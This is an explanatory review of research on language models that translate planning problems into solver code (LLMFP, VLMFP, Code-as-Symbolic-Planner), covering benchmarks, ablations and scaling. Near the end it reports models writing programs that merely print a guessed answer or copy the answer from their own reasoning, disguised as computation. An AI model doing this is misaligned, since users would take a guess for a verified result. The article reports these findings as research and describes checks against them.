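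To test whether o1-preview had failed only because it misunderstood the descriptions, the researchers gave it the coffee problem as a finished mathematical formulation. Its score rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%, so finding the cheapest plan was hard for it even when it didn't have to formulate the problem itself. Current models would probably do much better.

Mystery Blocksworld is the best evidence that LLMFP works from the stated rules. It has the same structure as Blocksworld but different names. Actions are called things like "attack" and "feast", and an object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. The renaming cut o1-preview's score from 88.4% to 31.9%, while LLMFP with Claude rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. LLMFP with GPT-4o fell to 77.7%, mostly because GPT-4o left out the unstated false facts more often when the names made no sense.

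LLMFP automatically finds the shortest plan in these tasks, but the baselines were not instructed to do so, which could have made the comparison unfair. When the researchers reran the baselines with that instruction, o1-preview's average on the four tasks changed little, from 68.1% to 67.0%, compared with 87.5% for LLMFP with GPT-4o.

### Removing one stage at a time

Hao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with individual stages removed. Without the definer, the coffee score fell from 64.7% to 8.6%, as one might expect in a problem with so many implicit constraints. Without the formulator, the average on the four sequence tasks fell from 87.5% to 0.1%. Those tasks already skip the definer, so removing the formulator meant the model had to write code straight from the description.

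The researchers conclude that removing any stage lowers performance. This holds on average, but accuracy on Warehouse rose from 72% to 90% (36 to 45 correct queries) without the definer. The main failure on that task was that the model's code replaced the supplied distance function with one that always returned 1, which made every station equally far away. The definer may have made this error more likely, but the experiment doesn't show why.

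Self-assessment made the biggest difference on Workforce, where it raised the score from 27.3% to 92.2%, and made no difference on Task Allocation. It could also cause new problems. When a coding error kept Z3 from solving a Gripper problem, the model sometimes attributed the failure to too few steps in the plan and added a second loop inside the existing one, which made the program run forever.

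### What "anything" leaves to the user

LLMFP needs a clear and complete task description, the data, and a layout for the answer, but no examples from the task. Some tasks also need helper functions such as `update_data`, which helps substantially because describing what stays the same is one of the harder parts of encoding a sequence of actions.

The prompts contain examples too, though from other problems. For single-decision tasks, one example selects blocks after demand rises by 9% and rounds the result up, and another finds the shortest route through ten cities. These are quite similar to the Coffee and Warehouse tasks. The example for sequence tasks moves packages by truck and plane, which somewhat resembles moving balls between rooms. Hao and colleagues kept the examples the same across tasks, so the claim of "no task-specific examples" is correct, but the tests don't show how LLMFP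 would do on a problem unlike any of its examples. They also used different prompts for the two types of problem and adjusted some wording for Claude.

The 2,012 queries use only nine problem descriptions, so they provide narrower evidence than 2,012 separate problems would. All 266 coffee queries, for example, concern the same company and fall into seven types, such as a rise in demand or the loss of half a supplier's beans. In an additional test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, LLMFP scored 80% on 15 queries.

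LLMFP still found the best plan for 46 of 50 Blocksworld queries after a language model paraphrased the task description. Ambiguity was a bigger problem than rewording, especially in questions that begin with "why".

One coffee query asks why the company uses supplier 2 for roastery 2. The dataset's intended answer comes from forbidding that route, which raises the cost by 50 to 2,520. A model could also reasonably require the route, which leaves the cost at 2,470. LLMFP's prompts already include an instruction to test the opposite of whatever a "why" question asks about, but the model still sometimes wrote code for the wrong case. A similar problem occurred in Workforce, where one query asks whether a worker named Gu could move from one Sunday to another. The model sometimes wrote code that made the move optional for the solver when it should have been required.

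Hao and colleagues respond that such questions confuse people as well, and that users can add an example where needed. They tried this on the coffee task by replacing the formulator's two general examples with one coffee example, a different one for each of the seven question types. The average score rose by 24.2 points, with the largest gain on the "why" questions. This is practical for a company that asks the same kinds of questions every week, but someone again has to write examples, though far fewer than for the travel planner.

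### Choosing a solver, and waiting for it

LLMFP can use other solvers if someone changes the prompts. The researchers chose SMT over PDDL partly because PDDL's rigid file format does not suit problems like the coffee company's. They also argue that PDDL planners do not guarantee completeness. This is too sweeping, since some planners, including Fast Downward with the right settings, guarantee a shortest plan. The file format is reason enough to choose SMT for a system that has to handle both types of problem.

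They argue against MILP mainly on practical grounds, since Z3 is free and Gurobi requires a license. The method does not seem to depend on the choice of solver, because the stages stay the same and the Gurobi version of the coffee program follows the same logic.

With GPT-4o, a query cost about 10 cents on average, roughly a seventh of the cost of planning a trip with the travel planner. Some Workforce queries exceeded the solver's 15-minute limit, and Hao and colleagues expect searches to be slow when a large database allows many possible plans. They suggest having the solver try promising options first, or accepting any valid plan when the best one isn't needed. The second suggestion saves time but can produce plans like the travel planner's 16-hour taxi ride.

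## Whether the approach holds for larger problems and for images

LLMFP's coffee company has only a few suppliers, roasteries and cafés. Real companies can have thousands of each, which gives the solver more combinations to search and the language model more facts to write down correctly.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well three models could write formal descriptions of block-stacking problems with 5 to 100 blocks in *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (later renamed *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*). They supplied the rules in PDDL, so the models only had to write the file describing the starting position and the goal. Gemini 3 Flash wrote this file correctly every time, even with 100 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^165 ways. When the models planned directly, none solved more than 20% of the problems with 30 blocks.

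A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got more than 70% of the files correct for problems with up to 80 blocks, but only 30% at 100 blocks. It reached 100% accuracy when the researchers had it translate one sentence at a time, so it had struggled with the length of the text rather than with any single fact.

These scores measure translation rather than finished plans. The planning program often crashed or ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each file with a correct one and counted a perfect match as a plan. A user with 100 blocks might have ended up with a correct encoding but no plan.

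### One sentence, fifteen thousand facts

The block descriptions in that test were long because they listed every fact separately. People usually describe large problems more briefly. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples is a set of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. If the odd-numbered blocks sit separately on the table, the PDDL file needs 15,002 starting facts: 4,999 for blocks on other blocks, 5,001 for blocks on the table, 5,001 for blocks with nothing on top, and one for the empty arm.

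In the original abstract, one line in such cases expands into "exponentially many" formal lines, while the later version has "polynomially many". Both can be right. With *n* blocks there are about *n*² possible facts of the form "x is on y", which is polynomial in *n*. But changing 10,000 blocks to 100,000 adds only one digit to the sentence and multiplies the number of facts at least tenfold, so the growth is exponential in the length of the number.

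The remedy is to have the model write a short program that generates the file. If block 2 is at the bottom, these two lines of Python produce all 4,999 facts about the stack:

```
for i in range(2, 10000, 2):
    facts.append(f"(on block{i+2} block{i})")
```

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 270 briefly worded problems about blocks, elevators, deliveries and serving sandwiches to children. The two stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kept perfect scores as the problems grew. Writing the files out in full was less reliable, though it worked well on some tasks. With 300 children to serve, Gemini got 80% of the files right and DeepSeek 90%, but neither could complete a file for 1,000 children.

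A generator program can also spread one mistake across many facts. In a sandwich problem, the groups of children started at child 2, but Qwen's loop started them at child 1, which sent several children to the wrong table. Still, a person can read a ten-line loop, whereas reading a file of 15,000 facts is hardly practical.

LLMFP's model already writes Python code in much the same way, so Z3's search time is a bigger concern than long files.

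### The formal language matters

How well translation scales also depends on the language the model translates into. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, using schedules in which actions take different amounts of time and some can run in parallel. They generated 600 problems with 5 to 100 actions and tried four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B.

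Direct planning fell from 96% correct at 5 actions to 5% at 100. Translation for CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google, averaged 94% and reached 83% at 100 actions. Three of the four models stayed above 94% at that size, so GPT-5-mini accounts for most of the drop. Translation into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that handles time, averaged 5% and was at zero from 80 actions onward.

The difference comes from how each language expresses a simple dependency. To make step 4 wait for step 2, CP-SAT needs one constraint:

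start of step 4 ≥ start of step 2 + duration of step 2

In PDDL2.1, the model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done", make step 2 produce it, make step 4 require it, and include the right facts in the goal. If it omits one of these, the planner can still return a schedule, but may skip actions. The PDDL files contained only about 10% of the required dependencies, compared with 99% for CP-SAT.

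Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models had misread the problems by having them list the actions, durations and dependencies in a neutral format, which an ordinary program then converted into PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so the models had understood most of the problems but failed at writing PDDL.

This supports LLMFP's choice of constraints over PDDL, although the study did not test SMT. It is weaker evidence for a general-purpose system, because people designed the CP-SAT format specifically for schedules. The CP-SAT method scored zero on ten kitchen tasks from an older benchmark, where a robot's smaller movements also mattered. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to bookkeeping for the simulator. They built a new set of kitchen tasks without this bookkeeping, and the method scored 98.8% on those tasks.

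When conditions changed partway through a kitchen task, the score dropped to 46.1% because the models made mistakes rewriting the whole specification. It recovered to 84.5% when the models changed only the affected constraints and left finished and running actions unchanged.

### Where direct reasoning does as well or better

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared having language models answer problems directly with having them translate the problems into Python or Z3 code. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on calendar scheduling, meeting planning, trip planning and logic puzzles. Direct answers did better in about two-thirds of the 24 pairings of model and task.

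Translation also got worse as problems got larger. In 10 of 12 pairings, Python programs solved less than half as many of the most constrained problems as of the least constrained ones. In most semantic errors, the model encoded a constraint wrongly, for example by treating a start time as an end time.

These programs came from one short prompt, with up to five revisions if the code crashed or found no plan. Amonkar and colleagues deliberately left out specialized pipelines such as LLMFP, so their result doesn't show whether LLMFP's extra stages would have helped. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) runs LLMFP with its original prompts as part of a study of how robust such planners are. Hao and colleagues' published scores for LLMFP come from 2024 models, so it's unclear how much LLMFP would improve a current model's results.

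Translation can also hinder plan checking. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 decide whether plans were valid. It was right 99.6% of the time when it answered directly. When it wrote a formal model for a checking program, accuracy was 95.9%, excluding the 7% of cases that gave no verdict. Some of its formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was supposed to do.

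A planner helps some models much more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model writes PDDL files and repeatedly repairs them. On four sets of planning puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% alone and 98% with the system, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 98% both ways. On calendar, meeting and trip planning, the system changed neither model's score by more than four points. Another language model graded the answers, so small differences are unreliable.

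Some models now match specialized planners on large problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 tasks in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, GPT-5 solved 205, and the best conventional planner solved 234 in up to 30 minutes per task. When all names were replaced with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 solved only 152. Gemini solved 34 of the 45 block-stacking tasks, which had up to 477 blocks. Direct planning collapsed by 30 blocks in the models Jiang and colleagues tested, but these results show that it does not always do so.

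Solvers still have advantages over these models. Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan with a separate program, since a model can return an invalid plan or fail to find one that exists. They accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest, and conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plans. Those planners also ran on a single processor core, often for seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics chips. Because the tasks were already written in PDDL, the study did not test whether a model can identify the unstated requirements in an ordinary request.

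### From a picture to a set of rules

LLMFP and the travel planner take text as input, so a robot that used them would need someone to describe its surroundings. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents VLMFP, which starts from a picture and a written description of the rules. It uses two vision-language models, which process images and text, to write the two PDDL files that a conventional planner needs.

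One of its test problems is FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into holes in the ice. VLMFP handles it in four steps:

1. A small model, SimVLM, describes where everything is in the picture. A large model, GPT-4o, uses this description to write both files.
2. A program checks that the files are valid and fit together. If the problem file mentions ice holes but the rules never define them, GPT-4o has to rewrite the files.
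3. The system generates random sequences of moves and compares what SimVLM predicts with what the PDDL rules allow.
4. If they disagree, GPT-4o receives an explanation and revises the files. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the two agree and the planner finds a plan.

The comparison runs in both directions. Let *a* be the share of move sequences possible in SimVLM's simulation that the PDDL rules also allow, and let *b* be the share of sequences possible under the PDDL rules that SimVLM also allows. The score is

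*m* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If the PDDL rules leave out the holes, every sequence that SimVLM allows still works under them, so *a* = 1. If half the sequences allowed by the PDDL rules run into a hole, *b* = 0.5 and *m* is about 0.67. If the rules instead forbid too much, *a* falls.

The researchers trained SimVLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 430,000 examples from six grid worlds. To test the whole system, they had it write the rules from one picture and reuse them on 100 new problems from the same world, and they repeated this with 15 starting pictures. The table compares VLMFP with the best baseline, in which GPT-4o received SimVLM's descriptions but wrote the files without the revision cycle. "New look" means the graphics differed from those in SimVLM's training.

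| World | Baseline, familiar look | VLMFP, familiar look | Baseline, new look | VLMFP, new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 88.1% | 95.2% | 77.1% | 81.1% |
| Maze | 87.5% | 88.7% | 74.9% | 82.8% |
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.4% | 25.1% |
| Package | 0.0% | 75.2% | 19.0% | 53.4% |
| Printer | 7.2% | 58.7% | 22.1% | 61.0% |
| Overcooked | 1.1% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Average | 30.7% | 70.0% | 32.3% | 54.1% |

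Revision made little difference in the two simplest worlds, but success in the others depended almost entirely on it. GPT-5 solved only about 12% of the problems when it planned directly from the pictures, but it had not received SimVLM's training on these worlds, so the baseline in the table is the fairer comparison.

New graphics lowered VLMFP's success most where SimVLM misread the picture. SimVLM's share of correct descriptions fell from 74.9% to 51.6% in Sokoban and from 99.2% to 65.6% in Overcooked, and VLMFP's success fell by more than half in both.

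The researchers also tested VLMFP on two 3D tasks, with 100,000 new training examples for each. It succeeded in 92.4% of block-assembly trials with familiar appearances and 85.9% of those with new ones. In a task for several robots, the success rates were 80.3% and 73.6%.

An outside study supports the general idea with newer models and real photographs. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B did much better when they wrote PDDL problem files than when they planned directly. This task was easier than VLMFP's because the researchers supplied the rules. The files always had valid syntax, but the models tended to leave out true facts. For instance, they would record that a block was on the table but not that its top was clear. Qwen's main difficulty was seeing how objects related to one another.

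### A check against another model

VLMFP checks its PDDL rules only against SimVLM, which can be wrong. In familiar-looking worlds, SimVLM correctly predicted the results of actions 85.5% of the time. When it is wrong, a disagreement could lead GPT-4o to change a correct rule. If both models make the same mistake, the check will miss it. The check's random moves may also never reach a situation where a rare rule matters.

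Hao and colleagues point out that VLMFP does not need access to the game while it writes the files. But SimVLM learned from examples with known outcomes, which presumably came from programs that already contained the rules. For a truly new environment, someone would have to produce such examples or hope that SimVLM's training applies there too.

The researchers trained SimVLM on 15 variants of FrozenLake's rules and tested it on five others. On four of these, it predicted and explained the results correctly in 59% to 99% of cases. The fifth introduced a freezing effect that makes the player miss the next action. SimVLM explained this effect correctly in 71.1% of cases but applied it in none. Because the check uses SimVLM as its reference, it could lead GPT-4o to remove a freezing rule that GPT-4o had encoded correctly.

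In MIT AeroAstro's *A better method for planning complex visual tasks*, Fan said the framework "can generalize when the rules change". This claim is broader than these tests, which covered one game and used only the small model.

### Letting the model write the solver

*Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser approach from Fan's group, in which the language model writes the whole planning program, including the search. The same model also writes a program to check the answer and uses the results to request improvements, for up to three rounds. A fixed script checks the code for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches, because models often write code that just prints a guess. In a block-stacking example, the first program printed a list of moves, the second searched but was too slow, and the third used a faster search that tried promising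 moves first.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on seven robot tasks, including stacking blocks and steering drones through a gap. The average gain over the best baseline was 24.1 percentage points (18 with GPT-4o, 35 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 with Mistral-Large). The strongest baseline, OpenAI's Code Interpreter, was included only in the GPT-4o comparison, so the other two gains may be overstated. With GPT-4o, the method scored 48.2% on block stacking, compared with 1.4% for the best baseline, but on a box-lifting task it scored 17.6%, below Code Interpreter's 19.6%.

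This flexibility comes with much less assurance than a solver provides, because the model can make mistakes in the search as well as in the encoding, and its checking program may repeat them. If the search finds no plan, the cause may be a bug or the 50-second time limit, so the user cannot tell whether a plan exists.

The model may also solve the problem in its reasoning and write the answer into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models and found that about 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of their answer from the model's reasoning. When that reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed its answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. The models solved more in advance when they wrote Python than when they wrote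 for Z3 or a PDDL planner. Hiding the problem's values until the program ran removed 97% of this advance solving without lowering accuracy. The same safeguard could be tried in Fan's systems.

Fan's group has used SMT solvers, PDDL planners and programs written by the model, and has not settled on one. In 2026, Fan told MIT AeroAstro that models might eventually act as agents that use the right tools for complicated problems. She said there was "still a long way to go" and that researchers still had to work out what the right tools are and how to incorporate them.
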